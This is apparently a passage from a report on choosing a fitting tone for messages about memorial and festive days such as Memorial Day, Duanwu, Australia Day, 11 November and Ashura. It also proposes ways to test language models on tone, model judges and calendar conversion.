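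Public celebrations of the Day of the Dead have also grown more cheerful. Mexico City held its first big Day of the Dead parade in 2016, after the James Bond film *Spectre* had invented one for its opening scene. Some Mexicans complained that the film and tourism were reshaping a family observance, while others enjoyed the parade and kept their altars at home. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the public parade and the family observance are separate occasions, even on the same weekend.

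The jazz funeral of New Orleans, which developed among the city's Black mutual aid societies, includes both mourning and celebration. A brass band walks with the coffin and plays slow hymns, such as "Just a Closer Walk with Thee". After the burial, or when the hearse pulls away, the mourners "cut the body loose". The band starts a fast tune, and a crowd of followers called the second line dances behind it. People know when to dance from the order of events, and dancing during the hymns would be out of place. The Day of the Dead has no such signal, so a visitor has to judge from the family whether to be solemn or festive.

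### "Happy Memorial Day"

In both customs, the people closest to the dead join in the celebration or at least expect it. On Memorial Day in the United States, many of the people having fun have no connection to the dead, which is a large part of why people argue over the greeting "Happy Memorial Day".

Memorial Day honours Americans who died in military service. It began after the Civil War as Decoration Day, when people laid flowers on soldiers' graves, and now falls on the last Monday in May. Ishak's *Two memorial days, two nations* describes its solemn side, with small flags beside rows of white headstones and families gathering to hear the names read. Elsewhere, shops hold sales and people barbecue. An American can get through the whole weekend without seeing a grave, whereas on Israel's memorial day a siren interrupts whatever people are doing.

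Critics of "Happy Memorial Day" often say that people use the greeting because they don't know what the day is for. A Gallup poll in May 2000 found that only 28 per cent of Americans knew. Many confuse Memorial Day with Veterans Day in November, which honours everyone who served, including the living. But the poll is more than 25 years old, and it measured what people knew, not how they felt. Plenty of people know whom Memorial Day honours and still say "happy" because they say it about any day off.

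In 1971 Congress moved Memorial Day from 30 May to a Monday, which created a long weekend. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large veterans' organisation, argued in 2002 that the change had undermined the day's meaning. Senator Daniel Inouye, who lost an arm in the Second World War, repeatedly introduced bills to restore the old date until he died in 2012, but none passed. In 2000 Congress asked Americans to pause for a minute at three in the afternoon on the holiday.

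Politicians of both parties have misjudged the wording of Memorial Day messages. In 2018 President Trump wrote "Happy Memorial Day!" and added that the fallen would be happy and proud to see how well the country was doing. In 2021 Vice President Harris posted a smiling photograph of herself with the words "Enjoy the long weekend". People replied angrily to Trump because he had used the dead to praise his own record, and to Harris because she had not mentioned them.

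There is also a good case for celebrating on Memorial Day. Some veterans and bereaved relatives say that the dead fought so that families could spend a weekend like this, and would have wanted to be at the barbecue. The US flag code gives some support to the view that mourning shouldn't fill the whole day, since it has people fly the flag at half-staff only until noon and then at the top of the pole for the rest of the day.

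It is unclear how many bereaved families mind the greeting "Happy Memorial Day", since most of the evidence comes from those who write articles or give interviews. But those who do mind have a strong claim to be heard, because the day commemorates their dead. Counting how often Americans write the phrase would show only that it is normal. Language models learn from text in which it is very common, so they could easily treat it as harmless.

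### A "happy" or a "peaceful" Dragon Boat Festival

In the Chinese argument over the Dragon Boat Festival, the sides are reversed, with ordinary social media users demanding solemnity and scholars defending the word "happy". The festival, called Duanwu in Chinese, falls on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month. People race boats and eat *zongzi*, sticky rice wrapped in leaves. Many also associate it with Qu Yuan, a poet and statesman who drowned himself in the Miluo River. *I Wish You a Safe and Healthy Dragon Boat Festival* (Zhao, 2022) gives the familiar story that people went out in boats to save him, beat drums and threw rice into the water to keep the fish from his body.

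Zhejiang Online reported in 2016 that a message was spreading on WeChat, China's main messaging service, telling people to wish each other *ankang* (peace and health) at Duanwu instead of a happy festival. The message called Duanwu a festival of sacrifice to the dead. Besides Qu Yuan's drowning, it listed those of the general Wu Zixu, whose body went into the Qiantang River, and Cao E, a girl who drowned trying to save her father. It also described the date as a poisonous day and grouped the festival with Qingming, when families tend graves. Many people changed their greeting as a result.

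Yang Lihui, a folklorist at Beijing Normal University, replied that Duanwu is nothing like Qingming. The weather turns hot in the fifth month and pests multiply, so farming people hung up mugwort, burned herbs and drank wine containing the mineral realgar to keep insects and disease away. She said Duanwu was festive from the beginning. Zhang Yiwu, a professor of Chinese at Peking University, accepted that the festival commemorates Qu Yuan but argued that "happy" is the traditional wish. He quoted an eleventh-century poem by Yan Shu, in which joy fills ten thousand households, and an emperor's preface about ruler and ministers enjoying themselves together.

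The best evidence on this side may be a letter-writing manual from the year 856, which survived among the manuscripts of Dunhuang in north-western China. It contains a cheerful model invitation for Duanwu, in which the writer rejoices at the arrival of the fine season, apologises for having only rice dumplings to offer, and asks the guest to come.

So "happy" is not a modern blunder, but the worry behind the WeChat message is old too. Wenhui Bao (2015) quotes the Tang dynasty poet Chu Chaoyang complaining that people praised the festival while nobody made offerings at Qu Yuan's shrine. Wu (2025), in *公共化與現時性* (roughly, "Becoming Public and Current"), studied Duanwu articles in Shanghai newspapers from the 1920s and found humorous pieces alongside discussions of Qu Yuan's suicide and what he meant for the present.

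Both camps rely heavily on how the festival began, which is a weak basis for either position. China Daily's *Things you may not know about the Dragon Boat Festival* (2025) says that its birthplace is still widely debated and that several legends explain how the festival began. Lin Chaoxia, of Xiamen University of Technology, took a more sensible view in a China News Service interview carried by Zhejiang Online. She believes the festival began with sacrifices to Qu Yuan, but that boat races and dumplings overtook that purpose as people passed the festival down. People might therefore say "peace and health" because of the festival's origin, but "happy" is also fine given its later customs.

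"Peace and health" suits the festival even if Yang is right that it began as protection against summer diseases rather than as a memorial to Qu Yuan, an advantage its promoters seem to have missed. "Happy" is also unlikely to offend anyone in mourning, since Qu Yuan died in the third century BC. Plenty of Chinese people treat the argument as a joke. H.W. (2013), in *the Dragon Boat Festival*, a mock petition on the White House website, asked the Obama administration to regulate the greeting and burn anyone who said "happy". A blogger in China Daily's *Happy Dragon Boat Festival?* (2017) compared the dispute to the one over sweet and salty dumplings.

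### Australia Day and Invasion Day

Australians disagree about the meaning of Australia Day. It marks 26 January 1788, when Arthur Phillip raised the British flag at Sydney Cove and began the colony of New South Wales. The public holiday includes citizenship ceremonies, awards and concerts. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and others who march with them, call it Invasion Day because, to them, it marks the start of Indigenous people's loss of land and a great many deaths.

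The objection dates back to at least 1938. That year, Sydney celebrated the 150th anniversary of Phillip's landing with a re-enactment, and the organisers brought in Aboriginal men from the far west of the state to take part. On the same day, Aboriginal activists including Jack Patten and William Ferguson held a Day of Mourning in a hall in the city, where they protested against the treatment of their people and demanded full citizenship.

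Defenders of Australia Day usually say it celebrates the country Australia has become, including its migrants, many of whom became citizens on that day. They add that Australians can acknowledge past wrongs and still celebrate their country. In opinion polls, more Australians have generally favoured keeping the date than moving it. Indigenous Australians also disagree among themselves about the day. Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, an Indigenous senator, has opposed changing the date, while some people prefer the name Survival Day and spend it at the Yabun Festival in Sydney, celebrating the survival of Indigenous cultures with music and dancing.

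Opponents reply that Australia could celebrate all of those things on another date. This seems a strong point. Every state and territory has held the holiday on 26 January itself only since 1994, so the tie between the date and the celebration is more recent than it looks. Defenders can answer that any founding date in a colonised country will be linked to some injustice, and that moving the holiday wouldn't end the argument.

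Anyone who writes "Happy Australia Day" or "Invasion Day" takes a side by using that name, however polite the message is. Saying nothing may not avoid the dispute either. When the supermarket chain Woolworths stopped stocking Australia Day merchandise in 2024, citing falling demand and public debate about the day, the leader of the opposition called for a boycott.

### One commemoration or several

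Sociologists have studied how groups commemorate a past they can't agree on. The standard example is the memorial in Washington to Americans who died in Vietnam. Wagner-Pacifici and Schwartz (1991), in *The Vietnam Veterans Memorial*, noted that research in Durkheim's tradition dealt mostly with monuments to a society's glories. The Vietnam War ended in defeat, and many Americans thought it wrong, but like other wars it had required courage and sacrifice from those who fought. The problem was how to honour the soldiers without praising the war.

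Maya Lin's memorial, which opened in 1982, was a wall of black granite set into the ground and inscribed with the names of the dead in the order they died. It was designed without a judgment on the war. Some veterans hated it, and one called it a "black gash of shame". The compromise was to add a flag and a more traditional bronze statue of three soldiers. Beddie quotes the sculptor, who described the figures as standing on the shore of a sea of names, "standing vigil before it". A sculpture for the women who served followed in 1993.

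The Vietnam Veterans Memorial allows for several views of the war. Visitors can read the wall as an accusation or a tribute, look at the statue of three soldiers, or leave a letter or a pair of boots for a friend. Sturken, in *The Wall, the Screen, and the Image*, writes that the memorial became a central icon of "healing". But it doesn't allow for every view, because it names only the American dead and not the far more numerous Vietnamese dead.

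Vered Vinitzky-Seroussi, an Israeli sociologist, calls this kind of commemoration multivocal, meaning that people with different interpretations of the past share one place, time or ceremony. *Commemorating a Difficult Past*, her 2002 paper, contrasts it with fragmented commemoration, in which separate events at different times and places offer different accounts to different audiences. Her case was the commemoration of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister whom a Jewish opponent of his peace policy shot dead at the end of a rally in Tel Aviv in 1995. Some Israelis mourned him as a statesman at an official ceremony, while others gathered in the square where he was shot and mourned his policy as well.

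She explained the difference by three conditions. Fragmentation is likely when the political culture contains a lot of conflict, the event still matters to current politics, and the people promoting its memory are powerful. This fits Rabin's case, because his killer had acted against a peace process that Israelis were still arguing about. But even under these conditions, an institution can sometimes produce agreement. *Commemorating narratives of violence* (2001), a study of Rabin's memorial day in Israeli schools, concluded that people can recast even shameful and divisive events in a way that everyone accepts, by emphasizing unity and national pride. Pupils presumably then hear less about why the killer did it.

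The same thing may be happening to Israel's Independence Day. On the evening of 21 April 2026, the state held its usual torch-lighting ceremony on Mount Herzl. The Times of Israel's *Israel kicks off 78th Independence Day festivities with annual torch-lighting ceremony* (2026) listed Argentina's president, Javier Milei, among the torch-lighters. The Times of Israel's *Thousands take part in alternative torch lighting ceremony in Tel Aviv* (2026) described a rival event that opponents of the government held that night. One speaker there, the cousin of a former hostage, called the massacre of 7 October 2023 the greatest disaster in the country's history. Katz and Handelman had treated the torches as a display of what Israelis share. Now that there are two ceremonies, it matters a good deal which one a message congratulates people on.

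Australia's 26 January looks fragmented too, with marches and citizenship ceremonies held a few streets apart. Anzac Day, on 25 April, when Australians remember their war dead, also looks fragmented, though less so. For *Fieldwork on Anzac Day*, Hartney, Alderton and Tower attended the 2015 dawn service in Canberra. They also examined a separate Indigenous remembrance service later that day, and protests calling for recognition of Australia's frontier wars.

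When a commemoration is multivocal, a writer can often find a sentence that people on all sides will accept, such as "We remember those who died in Vietnam". Any substantive sentence about a fragmented commemoration will suit one audience better than another, so the writer needs to know who will read it. A list that gave every date one correct tone would therefore be wrong about 26 January, whatever the tone.

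People who disagree about the best message for a day can still agree that some messages are bad. Americans who argue over "Happy Memorial Day" would nearly all object to a mattress advert with a soldier's grave in the background, and no one on either side of the Australia Day dispute would want to receive "Happy Invasion Day".

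## What a fitting message requires and how to test for it

Before choosing the words for a solemn or festive day, a writer has to work out which day it is, whom it concerns and whether to write at all. An early mistake usually spoils everything after it, since even a beautiful letter of condolence is no use to someone who is celebrating.

### Seven judgements

The following list is this report's own proposal. It arranges findings from scholars of ritual and memory in the order a writer would need them.

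1. Which day it is, and for whom. One date can carry several observances, and a reader may keep none of them.
2. What happened, and what people owe to whom. There may be dead, survivors or veterans with a claim to respect, or nobody of the kind.
3. How the person addressed relates to it. A widow and a tourist may get the same message.
4. What phase the observance is in, such as before or after sunset in Israel, or before or after the burial in New Orleans.
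5. Whether the speaker has standing, which is a relation to the event that entitles them to mourn, console or congratulate.
6. Which speech act fits. A speech act is what someone does by speaking or writing, and the main choices here are a greeting, a condolence, a tribute or silence.
7. Which words carry out that act in the reader's language and community.

People who often write such messages probably don't go through these steps one by one. The list is mainly useful for finding where a message went wrong. The Independence Day greeting that reaches Israelis at five in the afternoon, for example, has the right day and words but the wrong phase, so softer wording wouldn't help.

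You can usually find out which day it is and what happened from a calendar and some history, but philosophers disagree about what people owe the dead. *The Duty to Grieve Strangers* (2025), a paper from Virginia Tech, argues that people have a moral duty to grieve for members of their own political community who die because of systemic injustice. One of its main examples is Mamie Till-Mobley, who called on strangers to grieve after the murder of her son Emmett. The paper distinguishes this political grief from grief over a personal loss. Margalit also expected more of fellow countrymen than of foreigners, but he expected them to remember, which people can do without grieving.

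A company can avoid most of this disagreement by not claiming to grieve. Naming the dead and saying plainly how they died is respectful on either view.

### When congratulating and condoling succeed

J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, pointed out that people often use a sentence to do something rather than to report it, as when they name a ship or make a bet. He called these utterances performatives and listed six conditions for them to work properly. There must be an accepted procedure, and the people and circumstances must suit it. The participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure is meant for people with certain feelings or intentions, the participants must have them and act accordingly afterwards.

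If the procedure, the people or the execution is wrong, the act misfires, which means it doesn't take place. If only the feelings or the later conduct are missing, the act takes place but is hollow, which Austin called an abuse. For example, someone who says "I condole with you" without sympathy has still condoled, though Austin adds that they had no business doing so. A shop whose staff feel nothing on 27 January, Holocaust Remembrance Day, can therefore still honour the victims, although the act is hollow.

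Standing is harder to place in this scheme. Austin imagines a passer-by who sees a new ship, smashes the bottle against it and proclaims a name. The ship doesn't get that name, because nobody appointed him to name it. Nobody appoints a stranger to send condolences either, but a stranger who sends them still seems to have condoled.

The philosopher John Searle gives a reason for the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. He thought Austin sometimes wrote as if every such act needed an institution behind it, as christening needs a church, when many need only the rules of the language. Searle classed thanks, apologies, congratulations and condolences as expressives, in which a speaker expresses a feeling about something and takes its truth for granted. On this account, a stranger's condolence is still a condolence, though it may be presumptuous. Some apologies do need an office, however.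 A florist who apologises for a country's past crimes lacks the authority to do so, much like the man with the bottle.

Searle adds that the event has to concern the speaker or the hearer. Without some very special assumptions, nobody can congratulate a friend on Newton's first law of motion. Congratulations and condolences also differ in whether the event is good or bad for the hearer.

These conditions explain why a message can offend without containing a false statement. "Congratulations on your independence" presupposes that independence was good for the reader. "We are sorry for your loss", sent to a whole mailing list on 27 January, presupposes that every customer lost someone. A tribute such as "We remember the people murdered in the Holocaust" presupposes almost nothing about the reader, so it is the safest choice when a writer doesn't know who has suffered a loss. Searle's conditions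 are less helpful when an event was both good and bad for the same person, such as a victory in which a woman lost her husband.

Expressing sympathy can also create obligations for the speaker. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci gave the same requests to two assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one with a warm style and one with a neutral style. When a user asked about a rejected application, the warm assistant first said it was sorry they were dealing with that. Branch and Covaci note that a public body's chatbot would then be commiserating over the body's own decision. They conclude that a warm style is appropriate only as far as the system can meet the obligations it implies. They compared only three pairs of replies and had no users rate them, so this is an argument more than a finding. But it applies well to anniversaries. For example, an insurer that refused most claims after a flood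 should be wary of telling the town a year later that it stands with them.

Silence can also be a speech act, or close to one. Austin noted that people can perform many conventional acts without words, such as betting by putting a coin in a machine. A shop likewise honours the dead when it stops its tills for two minutes. Sending no e-mail doesn't perform any such act, but it is often acceptable.

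### One retailer on 11 November

Suppose a clothing chain with shops in Leeds, Ohio, Kraków, Shanghai and Cologne wants to send all its customers a message for 11 November. The end of fighting on the Western Front on that date in 1918 accounts for Armistice Day in Britain, Veterans Day in the United States and Independence Day in Poland. Singles' Day in China and the start of the carnival season in Cologne have more to do with the number eleven.

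| Place | The day | What to send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Remembrance Day | No e-mail, but a notice in shops that the tills will stop at eleven |
| United States | Veterans Day | Thanks to veterans, with a discount for them if the chain likes |
| Poland | Independence Day | Closing times and good wishes for the holiday |
| China | Singles' Day | The sale, jokes included |
| Cologne | Opening of carnival | An offer on costumes, only to customers in and around the city |
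| Country unknown, or no observance | None the chain can assume | Nothing |

In Britain, people keep a two-minute silence at eleven o'clock, and the main national ceremony takes place on the second Sunday of November, which was 8 November in 2026. A clothing chain has no particular standing to speak about the war dead, and customers don't expect to hear from it. A department store with a memorial to its own staff who died in the wars could suitably post a photograph of the names, but neither business should offer a discount code.

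Veterans Day honors living veterans as well as the dead, so it is fitting to thank veterans, and "Happy Veterans Day" is an ordinary greeting. A model that had learned only that 11 November is about dead soldiers might send condolences to living veterans.

Poland's Independence Day marks the end of 123 years of foreign rule in 1918. Congratulations are appropriate because the event was good for the people addressed and is part of their own history. Most shops have to close, so it also helps to include closing times. A foreign chain should wish its customers a happy Independence Day and leave "we won back our freedom" to Poles. It should also avoid political slogans, because nationalist groups organise a large march in Warsaw that many other Poles dislike.

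Singles' Day, on 11 November, began as a joke among Chinese students in the 1990s because the date is written with four ones, and the online retailer Alibaba turned it into a sale in 2009. A sober message for Singles' Day would baffle people. In Cologne, crowds in costume open the carnival season at 11:11 a.m. that day with the cry "Alaaf". Carnival-goers in nearby Düsseldorf shout "Helau", so an e-mail with "Alaaf" would be a comic gaffe there. Customers in Dresden probably need no message. The jokes should also stop before Germany's day of mourning for the victims of war, which fell on the following Sunday in 2026.

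Sending every message at the same moment would cause problems even if each text were right. An offer sent at noon Cologne time reaches Leeds at eleven, just as the silence begins. A delivery address is also only weak evidence of what a day means to someone, since a retired British soldier may live in Cologne.

### A test with two kinds of error

The test described here is also this reference's proposal, and nobody has run it. A researcher would give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the occasion, such as "Write a short message from our shop to our customers for Memorial Day" and the same request for Labor Day. Both are Monday holidays with long weekends and sales, so a model can't tell them apart by their place in the shopping calendar. Some prompts should give only the date, since the name of a day can reveal its tone.

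Each request would come in three versions. One states the country, one leaves it out, and one hints at it, perhaps with prices in pounds or the name of a local delivery firm. The hints must be neutral, since a mention of poppies would give the answer away. For 11 November, the version without a country has no single right answer, so researchers should score it separately. The best reply to it may be a question about where the customers are, or several drafts. Researchers should also ask the model directly, in a fresh conversation, what tone suits the day. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a cheerful message came from missing knowledge of the day or a failure to use that knowledge.

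People who live in the country would then say whether each message fits, is too cheerful, is too solemn or is wrong for some other reason, such as a claim to grieve that the sender has no standing to make. The two errors of tone need separate scores. Let S be the share of messages for solemn days that have the right tone, and F the same share for festive days. Balanced accuracy is their average:

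balanced accuracy = (S + F) / 2.

A model that is always solemn gets every day of mourning right and every festive day wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0) / 2, or 50 per cent. A model that is always cheerful also gets 50 per cent. Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure. On a test with 80 solemn days and 20 festive ones, the always solemn model would score 80 per cent without distinguishing between them.

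A model could realistically write a message that is too solemn. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) found that models rely too heavily on hedging, indirectness and other ways of keeping a respectful distance, even in positive situations where people would give a compliment. The study was about politeness in general, but a birthday message written that way could easily sound like bad news.

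Researchers should publish S and F as well as the average. A model with 95 per cent on solemn days and 65 on festive ones has the same balanced accuracy as a model with the figures reversed, but the second would hurt many more mourners. Researchers could give solemn days more weight in the average, but how much more is a moral choice, and readers can make it themselves if they have both numbers.

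Days that mix grief and joy, and days whose meaning people dispute, should form a separate set. For those days, reporting how residents disagreed about the right tone is more informative than declaring one tone correct.

A test of reasonable size might have 50 solemn days and 50 festive ones, with three versions of each request and five messages per version, for a total of 1,500 messages. The results would still be fairly rough. If a model got 45 of the 50 solemn days right, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 79 to 96 per cent. Collecting more messages about the same days would narrow this range only a little, since a model that hasn't learned what a day marks will probably get it wrong each time.

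*JuICE* (2026), a test of whether models can find cultural errors in other models' answers, is a good guide to recruiting the residents. Its researchers recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. That is sensible for finding clear mistakes, but it would be a poor rule for messages to the bereaved, where one person's objection may be the most important rating. Many of the recruits also came from universities, whereas a panel for Remembrance Day should include older people, veterans and bereaved families.

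The choice of panel can greatly change the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of experts and paid online workers. On four aspects of quality, the model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no such relation.) The workers weren't answering at random, since they agreed quite well with one another. The experts' ratings predicted the workers' no better than the model's did. Summaries have little to do with mourning, but a model could likewise agree with one panel and not another if one judged whether a message was pleasant and the other judged whether it honoured the dead.

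### How far a model can do the rating

Having five residents rate each of 1,500 messages would require 7,500 ratings. Researchers often save money by using a second model as the judge, so it matters how closely its ratings match people's.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure here. If a judge and a resident each approved 90 per cent of messages at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

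kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c),

so the two random raters would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures of this kind because raw agreement makes judges look much more consistent than they are when most answers fall into one class. It also found that judges agreed particularly weakly with one another about cultural sensitivity.

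Models are good at rating plain emotion. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared models' ratings of words and images with existing human ratings, and GPT-4o's often correlated with them at 0.9 or higher. The match was worse for arousal, or intensity. These are easy cases, though, because a single word or picture has no sender, reader or date to consider.

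Supportive conversation is closer to what the test needs. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Experts, paid online workers and models rated the replies on 21 questions. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.58 between experts. The online workers were less reliable. Experts agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

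*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports similar figures for emotional support, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between two model judges and the average of two experts. Averaging removes some of the experts' individual quirks, which makes agreement easier.

In both cases the user's distress was in the conversation, whereas a judge of messages for 11 November has to know about the day already. Results for other aspects of manner have also been weaker. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 pieces of model behaviour and found correlations from 0.60 for guardedness down to 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A judge might therefore be reliable enough to rank several models but not to decide whether a particular message should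 go out.

How closely a model's ratings match people's also depends on the language. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of formality and people's was 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 texts in each language. Hebrew speakers also agreed less with one another than English speakers did, so the model wasn't the only source of the difference.

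The most worrying results concern culture. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* cites earlier work in which model judges agreed less with people about answers involving culturally specific nuances. The 2026 paper advises researchers to treat skill in a language and knowledge of its culture separately. In an example from *JuICE*, a model wrote a story set in Indonesia that described the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The description contains nothing false, and a sentiment score would miss the problem.

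The best judge in that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged passages that are real errors with the share of real errors flagged. The six best judges found between 25 and 55 per cent of the errors of connotation, such as the jasmine, and only 19 to 31 per cent of the places where an answer left out essential cultural context. Definitions and examples of such errors helped one judge by only a few percentage points. Stronger models have come out since, but these are the errors a judge of remembrance messages would most need to catch.

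Judges can also be too generous. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with one human annotator on 1,238 answers, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.83 depending on the criterion. On one criterion the two ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but the judge's average score was about twice the annotator's. The correlation alone would have made the judge look excellent. In a test of tone, such leniency could pass many offensive messages.

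Researchers can correct a consistent bias if they have some human ratings. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treat a judge's score as

judge's score = β × people's score + γ × X,

where X stands for features of the text, such as its length or sentiment, and β and γ are numbers they estimate from the data. Even a simpler version without X, fitted to between 20 and 320 human ratings, predicted people's ratings better than the uncorrected judges did. With the features included, people rewarded positive sentiment more than all six judges did, though a combined measure of sentiment pointed the other way for three of them. It is therefore hard to guess in advance whether a judge would be too kind to cheerful messages or to solemn ones.

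The correction works on scores, so it can't supply knowledge that a judge lacks. If a judge lacks the association between jasmine and funerals, it will give the jasmine message the same score as a harmless one, and adjusting for length or sentiment won't separate them. Residents of each country in the test should therefore rate a sample of its messages, and probably all the messages for days that are little known abroad.

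## Identifying the day and what it means to those who keep it

Ashura, a day of mourning for Shia Muslims, falls on a different Gregorian date each year, and people outside the community often don't know when it is or what it marks. To draft a message for Ashura, a language model has to convert dates between calendars and have information about what the people who keep the day do and feel.

A model can easily identify the date of an observance but not what it means to the people who keep it, or the reverse. On Ashura, Shia Muslims mourn Husayn, a grandson of Muhammad who died at the battle of Karbala in 680, and many of them wear black and walk in processions. Many Sunni Muslims fast that day in gratitude for the rescue of Moses from Pharaoh, and in Morocco children get toys and sweets. A model can get the date right and still send good wishes to a family in mourning. It may also describe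 Karbala accurately but offer condolences ten days late.

### Finding the date

Ashura is the tenth day of Muharram, the first month of the Islamic year. That year has twelve lunar months of 29 or 30 days, or 354 or 355 days in all, so Ashura comes ten to twelve days earlier each year in the Gregorian calendar, the ordinary civil one. Anyone who knows one pair of matching dates can count from there. An example in *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025), a test of reasoning across calendars, matches 21 June 2060 with 22 Muharram 1483. Ashura comes twelve days before that:

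10 Muharram 1483 = 21 June 2060 − 12 days = 9 June 2060.

By the usual arithmetical rules, the Islamic year 1483 has 355 days, so Ashura in 1484 falls on 30 May 2061. A model that reused the previous year's date would be ten days late. The same rules put Ashura on 15 June in 2027.

The calculated date can still be a day out, because many communities begin the Islamic month only when someone has seen the new moon. Neighbouring countries may therefore keep Ashura on different days. Islamic and Hebrew days also begin at sunset, so some observances start the evening before. Jews fast on the ninth of the month of Av in memory of the destruction of the Temple in Jerusalem, but when that date falls on the Sabbath they fast on the Sunday instead. This happened in 2022, so a correct conversion of "9 Av" would have given the wrong day for the fast.

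Each question in the test gives today's date in one calendar and asks for a date some days, weeks or years away in another. One calendar is always the Gregorian, and the other is the Islamic, Hebrew, Persian, Chinese lunar or Shaka (India's national calendar). A question might give a Chinese date and ask for the Gregorian date of the Mid-Autumn Festival five years later. Miao and colleagues put 37,380 questions to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The questions used 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 as today's date. Average accuracy was 34.5 per cent, and no model exceeded 80 per cent on any of the 21 dates.

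Even that average probably overstates the models' ability. The right answer to every yes-or-no question was yes, so a model that agreed with everything would have got them all right. The six models scored about 19 percentage points higher on these questions than on those that required a date.

Two kinds of error matter most for messages. Accuracy fell sharply for future dates, which are the ones people need when they schedule a message. The models were also 4 to 17 points better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it, so they are more likely to answer correctly when asked what 9 June is in the Islamic calendar than when asked the more natural question of when Ashura is. Miao and colleagues suggest this gap arises because most web pages start from Gregorian dates. Four of the six models did better on named festivals than on plain dates, perhaps because festival dates are common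 in pretraining text. The models seem to recall dates more than calculate them, which would make a year like 2060 harder because less has been written about it.

Searching the web hardly helped. GPT-4o with a search engine averaged 44 per cent, and on future dates it gained less than one point over GPT-4o alone. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 59 per cent. Accuracy rose to 95 per cent when GPT-4o wrote a short program that called a calendar-conversion function. Most of the remaining errors came from bugs in the programs. The same function had produced the answer key, so the result shows that the model could use the tool, but not that the tool's date always matches the day a community keeps.

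The function accepts either a full date or the name of one of 21 festivals, and Ashura isn't among them. A model would have to know that Ashura is the tenth of Muharram before the function could help. A large model would easily know this, but it may not know the date of a less famous day. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger and can often run code, so 34.5 per cent is a poor guide to how an assistant would do today.

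### Chrysanthemums for a teacher and for a grave

A model can know the date of an observance without knowing what people do on it. *MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tests knowledge of customs from 13 cultures, with every question asked in 13 languages. Its automated pipeline turns a known custom into a short scene with a yes-or-no question, then rewrites the scene in two ways. One rewrite changes the detail that decides the answer, so that no becomes yes. The other changes an irrelevant detail, such as the person's age.

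One of the customs is that Chinese people bring chrysanthemums as a sign of respect and mourning. The first question was whether a young Chinese person could suitably give a teacher a bright bouquet of them on Teacher's Day. The reversed version moved the flowers to the grave-tending festival of Qingming and gave them to a dead relative. Huang and colleagues report these answers from Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3:

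| Who gives chrysanthemums to whom | Right answer | Llama, in English | Llama, in Chinese | DeepSeek, in English | DeepSeek, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A young person to a teacher | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| An elderly person to a teacher | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A young person to a dead relative at Qingming | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

In English, DeepSeek answered correctly that the flowers don't suit a teacher, but Llama did not. Llama may still have had this information, because it answered correctly in Chinese, and in English when the giver was elderly. Each model answered each question only once, with some randomness in its choice of words, so a second run might have produced different results.

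The Qingming version is more revealing because a model that connects chrysanthemums with mourning should approve of them at a grave, but only DeepSeek did, and only in Chinese. Chinese families usually take white or yellow chrysanthemums to a grave, and the question describes the bouquet as "vibrant", so the other models might have objected to the colour. But Llama approved of the same bouquet for a teacher, so colour is an unlikely explanation for its answer.

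The pattern extended well beyond questions about chrysanthemums. On the English questions about Chinese customs, DeepSeek got 90 per cent of the original versions right but only 35 per cent of those changed to reverse the answer, which is worse than guessing. Llama's accuracy fell from 86 to 49 per cent. Changing an irrelevant detail barely changed either model's accuracy. Across all 13 cultures, DeepSeek's accuracy in English fell from 87 to 50 per cent when the answer was reversed.

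Huang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had been trained on the source material. A simpler explanation is that the models lean towards no. In the chrysanthemum example, and in another about giving a clock as a birthday present in China, the answer to the original question is no and the answer to the reversed one is yes. A model that answered no whenever a question raised a delicate custom would do well on the originals and badly on the reversals, and changing the giver's age or nationality wouldn't affect its answers. It would correctly warn a school against sending chrysanthemums to its staff, but would wrongly give a florist the same warning about its Qingming display.

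### Customs that differ within a country

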